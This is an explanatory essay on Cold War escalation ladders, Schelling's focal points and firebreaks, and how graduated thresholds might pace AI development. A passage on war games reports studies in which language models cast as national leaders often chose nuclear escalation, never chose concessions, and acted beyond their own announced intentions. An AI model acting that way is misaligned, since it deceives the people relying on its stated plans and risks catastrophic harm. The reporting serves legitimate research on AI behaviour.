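# Escalation ladders and graduated limits on AI development

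## The single firebreak and why AI development seems to lack one

An escalation ladder is an ordered list of the steps by which a conflict can grow more severe, from ordinary peacetime at the bottom to all-out war at the top. American strategists drew up such ladders during the Cold War to work out where two nuclear powers might still stop once fighting had begun. The best known, by Herman Kahn, has 44 rungs. Proposals to slow or limit artificial intelligence (AI) development raise a related problem, because competing companies and states would have to hold back at the same points, and each would need some reason to believe that the others were holding back too. Graduated limits would set several such points as AI systems grow more capable, with conditions for moving past each one.

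A rung is one level of an escalation ladder. A threshold is a line between rungs where both sides expect behaviour to change, and a ladder may have many rungs but few thresholds. Some strategists thought a nuclear confrontation had only one threshold worth relying on, the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. They called it a firebreak, after the strip of cleared ground that keeps a forest fire from spreading. A firebreak is a single line so distinct that both sides expect restraint to hold there and expect little restraint beyond it.

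### The line between conventional and nuclear weapons

Both sides in a war know where the line between conventional and nuclear weapons lies without having to negotiate it. A nuclear explosion is very hard to overlook or explain away, so each side would learn of a crossing almost at once. Each also expects the other to treat first use as the start of a different kind of war, which gives both a reason to hesitate. The line is a little unclear in some cases. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study of escalation by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues for the US Air Force, describes Cold War worries that an observer might at first mistake a very powerful conventional explosive for a small nuclear one. Some governments might also see a nuclear detonation in space, aimed at satellites, as less than a full breach.

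In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a tradition of not using nuclear weapons, recognised by both sides, set them apart from other weapons (Schelling, 1980). Armies by then had nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use much like artillery, and he conceded that their technical characteristics no longer gave much reason to treat them as a class apart. The bombing of Japan in 1945 shows how much perception can differ from physical effect. RAND notes that the first firebombing raid on Tokyo caused more death and damage than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, yet American and Japanese leaders alike saw Hiroshima as the beginning of a new phase. The RAND study concludes that all thresholds ultimately exist in the minds of the people who observe them.

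Governments have tried to argue away the firebreak between nuclear and conventional weapons. In February 1953, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that the United States should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons, according to *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo* (Watts, 2013). Later that year, the president approved a policy document that said the United States would consider nuclear weapons as available for use as other munitions. Schelling discussed the episode half a century later in his Nobel lecture (online as *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*) and remarked that declaring a taboo extinct does not dispel it. The firebreak can still weaken, however. Watts thought in 2013 that it was narrowing in Russia, Pakistan, India and Iran, and possibly in China. *Nuclear Escalation Scenarios* (2026),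 a commentary in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, contends that American plans to rely more on shorter-range nuclear weapons will bring the American line closer to the Russian one.

### Why "no gas" is an easier rule than "some gas"

Schelling's account of how a line can hold without a physical basis or a treaty first appeared in the essay *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957), which became a chapter of the book. He gave small groups of people puzzles in which they won only if they all made the same choice without conferring. When asked to name heads or tails, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. When told to meet a stranger somewhere in New York at an unspecified hour, most of a sample from around New Haven picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them picked noon. Such an answer is a focal point, an outcome that people converge on without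 agreement because each expects the others to pick it.

Focal points also work between opponents. In another puzzle, two commanders each wanted as much territory as possible without a clash, and each had to draw a stopping line on the same map without talking to the other. Fourteen people on each side drew theirs along the river. The fifteen who ignored the river drew fourteen different lines, and only one of their 56 possible pairings matched. Schelling acknowledged that his sample was unscientific, and a puzzle played for a small prize is very different from a war, but the players who chose the river still matched far more often than those who chose anything else on the map.

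Schelling's main example from real war was poison gas, which the two sides in the Second World War left largely unused on the battlefield. A partial rule might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only for the defender, or only after a warning. Some such rules might have been sensible, and some might have been fairer between the two sides. But each would have raised questions of how much, where and under what circumstances, and an enemy who had to guess the proposed rule might easily have guessed wrong. "No gas" was a rule both sides could understand without guessing. Schelling added that failing to coordinate at the first attempt might spoil the chances of any limit at all, so there was little room for trial and error.

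No court or police force enforced the rule. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed chemical weapons in war, but Schelling denied that the treaty explained the restraint. In a later passage, which the blog Isegoria reproduces in *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he described the understanding as "enforceable only by threat of reciprocal use". This makes it a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party keeps because it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it.

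The cost has two parts. A side that uses gas can expect gas in return. It also loses the rule, and neither side can be sure of finding another in time to stop the war from widening. Schelling put none of this into symbols, but a simple inequality captures it. Let *g* be what a side gains by breaking the rule, *r* the harm it suffers from reprisal in kind, *L* the further harm of a war without limits, and *p* the chance that no new limit takes hold after the old one fails. The rule enforces itself as long as

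*g* < *r* + *pL*.

A firebreak is a limit for which *p* is close to one. Both sides believe that little will stop further escalation once it is crossed, and this belief partly deters them from crossing it.

### The case for a single line, and Brodie's doubts

Alain Enthoven, an economist at the US Defense Department, became the best-known advocate of the single firebreak in the early 1960s. Bernard Brodie, a RAND strategist who disagreed with him, traced this use of the word "firebreak" to Enthoven's speeches, particularly one in Los Angeles in February 1963. According to the theory, as Brodie (1965) describes it in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons is the only practicable basis for limits in war, because no line above first nuclear use is as easy to recognise. A limit on bomb size, for instance, would fail because the enemy could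 misjudge the size of an explosion, or deliberately exaggerate it, and reply with something larger. The resulting policy was to build up conventional forces so that weakness would not force the West to use nuclear weapons first.

Schelling reached much the same view of size limits from his work on coordination. Nuclear weapons come in a nearly continuous range of yields. By Watts's figures, the hydrogen device that the United States tested in 1952 was more than 500 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. Schelling observed that any particular line in that range is hard to defend because planners could draw it anywhere else. He proposed a test, though he did not report running it. Each person in a group would write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons without conferring, and they would win a prize if all the answers agreed. He predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-nothing limits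 would match other people's answers, while those who chose a yield, a distance or a rate of use would find few matches or none.

Brodie accepted that almost everyone now had to recognise a difference in kind between nuclear and other weapons, but he thought Enthoven's school put too much weight on it. In his view, they trusted a mechanical barrier when they should have been asking what the opponent wanted and feared. Their reasoning also seemed to him to assume that both sides would outbid each other in violence all the way up to the line and then gladly stop there, though he admitted that the firebreak's advocates would not have put it that way. Finally, the scheme works only if the opponent believes in the firebreak about as much as its advocates do. The Soviet Union apparently did not, and Brodie counted that as a benefit to the West. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet leaders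 backed away from any fighting at all, presumably because they expected no safe stopping place once it began. Brodie inferred their motives from their conduct, so Cuba is suggestive at best. His worry about outbidding does not depend on Cuba, and it applies to other fields too, because a single line some way up the scale leaves everything below it open to competition.

### Capability that rises by degrees

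Developers and regulators describe the power of an AI system mostly with numbers on a scale, such as the share of test questions it answers correctly or the amount of computation used to train it. Suppose two governments agree to stop at a score of 70 on some test. A system that scores 71 will look much like one that scores 69, and a negotiator who wanted 75 could defend that number about as well. In Schelling's bargaining example, someone who has been demanding 60 per cent and falls back to 50 can hold firm there, because an even split is an obvious place to stop. If the same person falls back to 49, the other side will expect the retreat to continue. Most numbers on a capability scale are like 49 per cent in this example, because they give negotiators no obvious place to stop.

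Gradual change is also harder to react to. RAND contrasts the firebombing of Tokyo and the attack on Hiroshima, which everyone recognised as new departures, with the American submarine campaign against Japanese shipping. That campaign grew from near insignificance until it was destroying the Japanese economy, yet no single action fundamentally changed the terms of the war. AI progress could follow the same course if it arrives as a series of modest improvements, with each release so close to the last that none seems to call for a response.

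The two rules that worked best in Schelling's examples, no gas and no nuclear weapons, both set the limit at zero, and no nearby limit would serve as well. A limit of zero is no longer available for AI as a whole, since companies already build and sell AI systems. A freeze at the present level would have some of the same appeal, because people readily converge on the status quo. But pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capability without stopping it, cannot use the present level as a fixed limit because that level keeps rising.

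The most promising candidate for a natural gap is the point at which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared AI that creates better AI to a nuclear chain reaction reaching its critical point. If the comparison were exact, AI would have a firebreak, because a chain reaction dies out below the critical point and grows above it, and physicists can calculate that point in advance. The statement gives little support for such a sharp line. It names no level at which anyone should stop, calls the effect of automation on the speed of progress hard to predict, and says that the world lacks the technical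 and governance tools for pacing. AI can also take over research one task at a time, and developers could not use a critical point as a place to stop if they could identify it only after passing it.

Schelling's requirement that limits differ in kind, not just in degree, applied to tacit agreements and to those that rivals reach through partial or haphazard negotiation. But AI companies and governments can negotiate openly, and an open proposal can make an arbitrary number stand out. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two people had to divide $16 without conferring, after a mediator had suggested $11 for one and $5 for the other. All fifteen respondents took the suggestion. He also noted that even a parallel of latitude had served as a boundary in Korea. However, he thought that open bargaining still depends on convergent expectations. If each side knows that the other would rather give a little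 ground than lose the agreement, each has a reason to push again when nothing distinguishes the proposed number from those near it.

So AI limits would probably have to rest on lines that people make, and several modest ones might together provide some of the stability of a single natural gap. Kahn held that there were further firebreaks inside a nuclear war, such as a rule against attacking cities or one against attacking each other's homelands. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Debate*, a survey of the debate from the 1960s, places both him and Schelling among those who refused to rule out a limited nuclear war. The Korean War had several limits at once, on territory as well as on weapons. With more than one threshold, there is still somewhere to stop after a breach, and competitors have less room to race before they reach the next limit.

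The rival answer is that each threshold weakens the others. The limits in Korea differed in kind, whereas AI thresholds might be several numbers on one scale, and each would remind the parties that the others could have been set elsewhere. Schelling also wrote that a limit gains authority from doubt about whether the parties could find another if it failed. In the inequality above, a credible fallback lowers *p*, which reduces the expected damage from a breach and, by the same amount, the penalty that discourages one.

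## Herman Kahn's ladder and the thresholds on it

Herman Kahn published his ladder in *On Escalation* in 1965. Five years earlier, in *On Thermonuclear War*, he had written as though escalation would probably run out of control, according to an article in the British magazine Prospect. The Cuban missile crisis came between the two books, and its outcome suggested that nuclear powers could manage a confrontation one step at a time. The ladder describes a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union. It runs from a quarrel in which the threats are half pretence to the uncontrolled firing of every weapon, and leaders choose at each rung whether to go on.

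### Seven groups of rungs, six thresholds

The 44 rungs form seven groups, and a threshold separates each group from the next.

| Rungs | Group | Some of its rungs | Threshold at the top of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | Ostensible crisis (1); solemn and formal declarations (3) | Don't Rock the Boat |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Show of force (5); harassing acts of violence (8) | Nuclear War Is Unthinkable |
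| 10–20 | Intense crises | Large conventional war (12); barely nuclear war (15); nuclear ultimatums (16) | No Nuclear Use |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Local nuclear war as a warning (21); declaration of limited nuclear war (22) | Central Sanctuary |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Demonstration attack on the enemy's interior (26); exemplary attacks on population (29); reciprocal reprisals (31) | Central War |
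| 32–38 | Military central wars | Formal declaration of "general" war (32); slow-motion war against weapons (34) | City Targeting |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Slow-motion war against cities (39); spasm or insensate war (44) | None |

The Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces Kahn's descriptions of the rungs, which explain what changes at each threshold. The "Don't Rock the Boat" threshold reflects the reluctance of two nuclear powers to start even a small crisis, since it might grow. Below this threshold, diplomats use the language of crisis, but nobody quite believes them. Above it, one side tries to coerce the other, for example by raising the stakes to make its own retreat less likely.

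On the rungs below the "Nuclear War Is Unthinkable" threshold, people know that nuclear weapons exist but do not really expect anyone to use them. Above it, most decision-makers and part of the public accept that a nuclear war might happen. The "No Nuclear Use" threshold separates nuclear explosions that both sides can treat as accidents or isolated episodes from open, deliberate nuclear attacks.

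The "Central Sanctuary" threshold protects the two homelands. Kahn suggested that the first step over it might be a "harmless" explosion on an empty desert or mountain top inside enemy territory. "Central War" is the traditional line between peace and war. Beyond it, commanders can draw on all the nation's resources, though they still try to spare civilians. They give up that restraint at "City Targeting". Kahn saw gradations even there, such as a slow exchange of one city for another, until control ends at rung 44. There, he wrote, "all the buttons are pressed" and the decision-makers go home, if they still have homes, a stage quoted in a hostile review in The New York Review of Books.

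Kahn's ladder has 44 rungs but far fewer places to stop. Kahn described "many relatively continuous paths" between a low-level crisis and all-out war (in Wohlstetter 2010, *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of his writings). On a continuous path, a leader on rung 27 has little reason to stop there rather than on rung 28. The thresholds give leaders a reason to stop, because crossing one shows the other side that the old limits no longer apply.

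Kahn also compared escalation to an elevator in a department store with seven floors. Each floor offers options of varying intensity, so a conflict can intensify without moving to another floor. Daniel Post, a former US Strategic Command officer who teaches at the Naval War College, drew the same distinction for Prospect. In his view, more Russian air sorties in Ukraine would not really be escalation, but a strike on NATO supply dumps outside the country would be.

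### A nuclear explosion below the nuclear threshold

Rung 15, "Barely Nuclear War", lies below the "No Nuclear Use" threshold. On this rung, someone sets off one or more nuclear weapons by accident or without authority during a conventional war or a high alert, or a government uses one on purpose and tries to make it look unintended. Kahn presumed that the other side would accept the event as an accident or a limited episode. On rung 21, just above the threshold, a government uses a nuclear weapon to warn, punish or bargain, and nobody can mistake its intention.

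Both rungs could involve the same weapon, target and damage. The rungs differ in what the opponent thinks was intended, and therefore in what the opponent expects next. So the threshold is a shared expectation about conduct, and it can still hold after an explosion that both sides treat as an exception.

It also gives governments a motive to fake accidents. In 2022, Russia accused Ukraine of preparing a dirty bomb, a device that scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. An article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) called the accusation an obvious fabrication and argued that it created a pretext for a "barely nuclear" war.

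Kahn named eight factors that determine how far a crisis has escalated, reproduced on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009). An outside observer could measure two of them, the damage done and the scale of the effort. Most of the others depend on what people believed beforehand or infer from the act. These include how provocative the act is, which precedents it breaks, how much resolve or recklessness it shows, and how close all-out war appears.

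These expectations change over time, and an act's place on the ladder changes with them. Kahn observed that keeping American strategic forces permanently at partial readiness would have drawn heavy criticism ten years earlier, but by 1965 hardly anyone in the United States objected. The practice had built up gradually and no longer looked like an escalation. He also admitted that exemplary attacks on population, rung 29, would belong much higher in any crisis of the mid-1960s. He placed them lower because he assumed that nuclear deterrence might become more stable.

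The "City Targeting" threshold was weaker still. The United States had more or less formally adopted a policy of attacking cities only in reprisal, but Kahn conceded that even Americans did not widely understand it or hold to it firmly. The threshold was therefore closer to a proposal than to an expectation both sides shared.

### Bargaining and finding places to stop

Kahn called the ladder a "scenario generator". An analyst could start with a minor incident, choose a sequence of rungs and work out how the crisis might reach its aftermath. The exercise helped planners notice options they might have overlooked, including ways to slow a crisis down. He did not offer it as a forecast and stressed that no path up the ladder was inevitable.

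Kahn also used the ladder to analyse bargaining. In a typical crisis, he wrote, either side could win by increasing its efforts, provided the other did not match the increase. Fear that the other side will react, or overreact, is then more likely to deter a government than the drawbacks of the step itself. A side with a marked advantage in one region of the ladder has what Kahn called escalation dominance there. The historian Lawrence Freedman told Prospect that such an advantage leaves the weaker side to decide whether to risk moving higher. Dominance at one level can thus create pressure to cross the next threshold. RAND found in its case studies that attempts at dominance more often led opponents to escalate in return.

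Kahn agreed with Enthoven that once a war had started, no other line was as clear as the one at first nuclear use. But he insisted, against those who saw no stopping place beyond that line, that other recognisable limits existed. He expected governments to become extraordinarily cautious after the first nuclear explosion if they had reliable control of their forces and understood the idea of a controlled response. In terms of the earlier inequality, he thought *p*, the chance that no new limit takes hold, could be well below one.

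Kahn thought that two or three uses of nuclear weapons would wear away the belief that they are exceptional, so uncontrolled escalation was more likely at the second, third or later use than at the first. He also warned that people can seldom restore a custom after breaking it, and that the world might be permanently worse off as a result. He therefore wanted each side to preserve existing thresholds, other things being equal. Rung 22, a formal declaration of limited nuclear war, shows how he thought leaders might set a new limit during a conflict. One side would announce which nuclear actions it intended to take and which it would tolerate from the enemy without escalating further.

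No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so nobody can check Kahn's claim about later uses against experience. He acknowledged that much of the subject had to rely on abstract reasoning, but he did report informal evidence that expectations could change. In 1965 he asked audiences how the US president would respond if a Soviet strike destroyed New York City, and the overwhelming majority suggested a call on the hotline to Moscow. He believed that five years earlier, even expert audiences would mostly have chosen immediate large-scale retaliation. He attributed the change to both serious and fictional discussion of controlled responses. However, an answer in a lecture hall may not predict a decision in a crisis. *War's Logic*, a history of American strategic thought, judges that Kahn argued "largely in vain" for escalation as a bargaining process with steps along the way.

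### Saliencies, falls and wormholes

Later writers kept the thresholds but moved away from the ladder. In *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977), the American political scientist Richard Smoke called the lines that limit a war saliencies. A saliency must be discrete and noticeable to all parties, like a national border or the entry of a new country into the fighting. Smoke defined escalation as the crossing of a saliency. This definition didn't depend on a fixed order of rungs or on nuclear weapons, and he used it to study wars from the Seven Years' War to the Spanish Civil War.

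Smoke's saliencies are visible to everyone, but RAND also allowed for thresholds that matter a great deal to one side and are invisible to the other. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target because they suited the task. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this as a major escalation. Italy saw a threshold in the use of American F-117 stealth fighters and refused to host them. This surprised US commanders, who saw little political difference between bombs dropped from an F-117 and from an F-16. Sometimes even good intelligence cannot reveal such a threshold, because leaders do not know how they will react to an act until it happens.

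RAND's main complaint about Kahn's metaphor is that "you cannot fall up a ladder". Climbing takes effort, whereas crises can escalate by accident or misunderstanding, and going further is usually easier than going back. The RAND study instead compares escalation to people crossing a steep and treacherous slope, with the worst outcome at the bottom. Schelling had used a similar image of two adversaries roped together on a curved slope that gets steeper towards a chasm, where neither knows exactly where they will slip.

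The study distinguishes three kinds of escalation, each with its own remedy. Deterrence can discourage a government from escalating deliberately. Clearer thresholds can help prevent inadvertent escalation, in which one side does not realise that the other will see its action as a breach. Training and tight control of forces can help prevent accidents. Clearer thresholds therefore help most when the parties would respect a line if they knew where it was.

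Rebecca Hersman, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, questioned whether modern crises pass through the rungs in order. In *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020), she argued that a conflict could jump from a level below conventional war straight to the strategic level. A cyberattack might cause such a jump if it disabled a warning system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, because the victim could think the attacker was preparing a nuclear strike. The thresholds in between would be of little use, since neither side would have stopped at any of them to reconsider. Hersman's argument concerns crises that have mostly not happened, so it identifies a weakness in the ladder but doesn't show how often it would matter.

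### The ladder in war games

War games give some evidence on whether players stop at the upper thresholds. The best-known is Proud Prophet, which the US government ran in 1983 with senior officials and actual American war plans. Paul Bracken, a strategist who took part, described it in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). The American side tried limited nuclear strikes to show resolve and restraint. The Soviet team did not see the strikes as restraint and replied with a massive attack. By Bracken's account, the exchanges would have killed half a billion people. This counts against Kahn's hope for firebreaks inside a nuclear war, but it was a single game and Americans played the Soviet leaders. A US Air Force war game in 2004 also ended in uncontrolled escalation, which surprised players and controllers and led the Air Force to commission the RAND study.

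Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a larger experiment with language models as national leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, each a confrontation between two nuclear powers. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 options that Payne adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, without numbers. An accident rule sometimes raised a nuclear-level action by one to three rungs, and only the player who took the action knew that the increase was unintended.

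At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones aimed at military targets) in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, the crisis reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out strategic war occurred only three times, and the accident rule caused two of those. The models took the step from conventional to nuclear weapons even though they described it as a different kind of act. They held back much more at the step from limited nuclear use to all-out war. In the nine games without a deadline, no player took that second step.

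This gives Kahn only limited support. A threshold above first nuclear use held better than the nuclear threshold itself, but it failed under pressure. All three strategic wars happened in the twelve games with deadlines, when a player faced defeat or a threat to its existence. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it went from a conventional operation on one turn to a nuclear campaign with several strikes on the next, and the accident rule turned that into strategic war. It skipped many of the intermediate options, which is broadly consistent with Hersman's argument.

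The models also rarely de-escalated. None of them chose any of the eight concession options during the tournament, and after a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Announced limits were less reliable when the stakes were higher. At low levels of conflict, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. However, in one match, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, even though one side slowly lost territory throughout.

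Payne's rules explain part of this behaviour. The player who chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, so conceding meant losing territory. Another rule gave threats of strategic attack less weight until someone had used a tactical weapon. Payne included it to preserve Kahn's firebreak, but it also gave players a reason to cross the firebreak, because their later threats would then carry more weight. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. The results show how these models behaved under these incentives, but 21 games with no human players for comparison cannot establish how governments would behave.

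A test without an opponent or a score produced far fewer nuclear choices than Payne's game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of CSIS and Scale AI, put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. None chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent. The contrast suggests that Payne's scoring and deadlines had a large effect, but the figures are not directly comparable. A long game offers many more chances to cross a threshold than a single question does, and the two studies used partly different models. The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent. When a model was given the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed in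 only 43 per cent of cases.

### Different ladders and frightened leaders

Kevin Tebbit, a former head of Britain's Ministry of Defence, told Prospect that the "flaw in the concept" was assuming that the opponent shared one's own rationality. British officials had mocked the ladder as "99 steps to Armageddon", and Britain and France lacked the forces to fight their way through its stages. The historian Beatrice Heuser doubted that one side would correctly read the other's intended signals. NATO's use of cruise missiles in Bosnia supports her doubt, because it sent a signal that NATO did not intend.

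Kahn had seen the problem and drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder that differed from the American one. His reply shows that an analyst can use the method without assuming identical views, but it doesn't explain how the two governments would find the thresholds they share. They can settle some of these by talking. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States explicitly warned Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons, which RAND cites as a statement that both clarified a threshold and deterred a crossing. The method works better for thresholds that a government can describe in advance than for those that leaders discover only when someone crosses them.

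Critics also object that the ladder assumes calm calculation. Freedman considers it "too neat", and dangerously misleading without Kahn's explanations. Post warned that decision-makers may believe they have more control than they do. In a real nuclear crisis, a few people might have minutes to decide, with poor information and in fear for their lives. Kahn answered that the public already expected its leaders to stay cool in a crisis, and he accepted that nobody really knew how likely things were to go wrong.

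The war in Ukraine gives Kahn's side some support. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, contrasts a Russian strategy of exploiting uncertainty with an American strategy of reducing it through "learning by doing". It finds that the American approach had managed escalation successfully so far, but names four challenges that could undo this. The case shows that leaders can proceed step by step under nuclear threats, but it does not test the upper half of Kahn's ladder, where the objection about calm calculation is most serious.

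### When the rungs are levels of capability

In a crisis, a government that takes no new step usually stays on the same rung. Accidents aside, moving up requires somebody to mobilise, threaten or attack, so leaders can respect a threshold by refraining from an unusual act. AI capability, however, rises through ordinary work. A company that carries on as usual will train a better system next year, and it can stay at a given level only by continuing to hold back, even though its competitors might not. A threshold on AI therefore has to interrupt normal business, and its supporters have to keep defending it even when nobody has done anything provocative.

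The nearest parallel to AI development on Kahn's ladder is the gradual acceptance of permanent nuclear readiness, which no single decision brought about. AI development also resembles an arms race more than a crisis. RAND left arms races out of its study of escalation, reasoning that they usually last long enough for governments to make deliberate decisions and carry them out centrally. This extra time could favour AI limits, since negotiators may have months rather than the minutes leaders have in a nuclear crisis. The advantage shrinks if capability rises quickly or if many separate companies make the decisions.

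De-escalation is also harder with AI. Kahn chose the image of a ladder partly because people can climb down one, though he cautioned that de-escalation usually requires both sides. Governments can stand down their forces, lift a blockade or return troops to their bases. An AI company can withdraw a product or restrict its use, but the trained model is a computer file that people with access can copy. The staff who built it also still know how, so even if the company deletes every copy, it can probably build the next one faster.

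Kahn was much less hopeful about giving up weapons than about limiting their use. In *On Thermonuclear War*, he called it "child's play" for a nuclear power to hide hundreds of bombs under a disarmament agreement, and he warned that the violator would have an enormous advantage if the arms race resumed. Similarly, a developer that crosses an AI threshold may keep most of what it gained even after it returns to compliance, whereas a state that backs away from a nuclear crisis gives up at least part of what it gained by escalating.

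## How small steps can make restraint hold

A single limit on AI would require each developer to give up the whole advantage of breaking it, in return for one promise from its rivals. The larger the advantage, the harder that promise is to believe. With a series of thresholds, each developer has to trust the others only as far as the next threshold. Schelling worked out this reasoning in the 1950s, and it is the main argument for having many thresholds.

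### Paying in instalments

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described two parties who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did too. If one pays first, the other will be tempted to keep its money. Both can foresee this, so they may never make the deal. Schelling's remedy was to divide the gift into a series of small contributions. Each party can then stop as soon as the other fails to pay, so neither risks more than one instalment. A party that cheats early saves a small sum and loses everything the other would still have contributed.

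Dividing a one-off deal into steps gives it some features of a long relationship. Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy the chance of more valuable agreements later. But each side must also believe that the other understands this. Small preliminary deals let both sides show that they do, so he advised adversaries facing a major issue to look for minor ones to practise on first. He worried that the Cold War powers might one day have nothing left to negotiate except the final disposition of all territories and armaments, and might then find it hard to begin.

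Threats can also be divided into small steps. If a donor threatens to end all foreign aid over a misuse of funds, the recipient may not believe it, because ending the aid would hurt both of them. A threat to cut aid a little for each small misuse is more believable, and after a few cuts the recipient knows what to expect. Schelling compared this to frequent college examinations, which keep a student's failure from depending on a single grading decision.

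He also advised against defining a transgression by "some critical degree or amount" when the harm builds up over many steps. This is compatible with his preference for simple limits such as "no gas", though the two seem to conflict. Simplicity helps rivals find a limit, and dividing a bargain into small steps gives them a reason to respect it once they have. AI companies and governments that negotiate openly may find it harder to keep to a limit than to find one.

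### Why two limits can hold where one fails

Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Let *G* be what a party gains by breaking a limit, and let *L* be the whole cost of the response, which corresponds to the entire right-hand side of the earlier inequality for the firebreak. Suppose that *G* is 100. Suppose also that cooperation brings the party a benefit of 10 in every later period, and that it values each period's benefit at 0.9 times that of the period before. It might do so out of impatience, or because cooperation has a 10 per cent chance of ending each period anyway. Losing that cooperation costs the party

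*L* = 10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 90.

The party gains 100 and loses 90, so it breaks the limit.

Now divide the same gain equally among *n* thresholds, and suppose that passing any of them without permission ends all cooperation. Restraint pays at each threshold if

*G*/*n* ≤ *L*.

Two thresholds are enough to make restraint hold, because a party that breaks one gains 50 but still loses 90. With ten thresholds, each breach gains only 10, so even a party that sees just a one-in-five chance of a response expects to lose more (18) than it gains. However, the injured side may be less willing to respond to such a small breach.

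A longer time horizon can replace extra thresholds. If the party values each period's benefit at 0.95 times the previous one, *L* rises to 190 and a single limit holds. But patience can also delay agreement. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), by the political scientist James Fearon, divides cooperation into a phase in which states bargain over terms and a phase in which they decide repeatedly whether to comply. A long future makes compliance easier to sustain, but it also gives states a reason to hold out for better terms, since they will live with those terms for longer. In the example, one extra point of benefit per period is worth 9 to the less patient party and 19 to the more patient one. Parties that negotiate each AI threshold separately would face this temptation every time.

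### Conditions on the penalty, the response and the last step

The argument fails if the penalty shrinks along with the step. If the party loses only *L*/*n* per breach, it compares *G*/*n* with *L*/*n*, and the number of thresholds cancels out. With two thresholds, each breach gains it 50 and loses it 45. With ten, it gains 10 and loses 9. It breaks the limit in both cases, as it would with a single threshold.

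The same cancellation appears in the model in *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022). One player, such as a manager, decides how much to entrust to another, such as a new employee. The employee then either cooperates, which continues the relationship, or betrays the manager, which brings a one-off gain but ends the relationship. Both the benefit of cooperating and the gain from betrayal are proportional to the amount of trust. If that amount never changes, its size makes no difference to the employee's choice. An employee who would steal from a full till would also steal from one a tenth as full if the job were worth a tenth as much.

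Schelling's small cuts in foreign aid carry the same risk. A penalty that matches the size of the offence is easier to believe, but it must still exceed what the offender gains. In the example with ten thresholds, a penalty of 9 for each breach does not deter, but a penalty of 12 does. A threat of 12 is much easier to believe than a threat of 90, so the injured side can keep its penalties modest as long as they somewhat exceed the gain.

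Speed matters as well. If a party can pass *m* thresholds before the others respond, restraint requires

*mG*/*n* ≤ *L*.

With two thresholds, a party that passes both before anyone reacts collects the full 100, so dividing the gain into steps has achieved nothing. Adding more thresholds over the same range of capability doesn't solve this, because a party that could have passed two widely spaced thresholds during the delay can pass four that are half as far apart, for the same gain. Whether restraint holds depends on how much the party can gain before the response takes effect, and for AI that depends on how fast capability rises.

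The response must also stop the offender from climbing further. Once the others have withdrawn all their cooperation, the offender has nothing more to lose from them and may as well take the remaining steps. If the others cannot prevent this, *m* equals *n* and the offender again compares 100 with 90. In the Red Cross example, a party can stop the cheat just by withholding its own next payment, but a government that stops sharing technology with a rival does not stop that rival from training a larger model.

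Dividing by *n* also assumes that every step is worth the same. If passing the first of two thresholds gains 5 and passing the second gains 95, the lower one holds and the upper one fails, because 95 still exceeds 90. This could be a serious problem for AI if most of the advantage arrives when AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Lower thresholds would then divide up only the small remainder, and negotiators would have to find usable stopping points within that transition to divide the rest.

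A known last step causes a different problem. Suppose the two Red Cross donors know which instalment will be the last. Nothing follows it, so the donor that owes it can keep the money without losing anything. The other donor expects this, so it has no reason to make the payment before that one. The same reasoning applies to each earlier instalment, back to the first, which game theorists call unravelling. Small instalments limit what each donor can lose, but they do not protect the final payment. In the example with two thresholds, the upper one holds only because cooperation still yields 10 a period after it, with no fixed end. An AI developer that expected to need nothing from its rivals after the top threshold would have no such reason for restraint.

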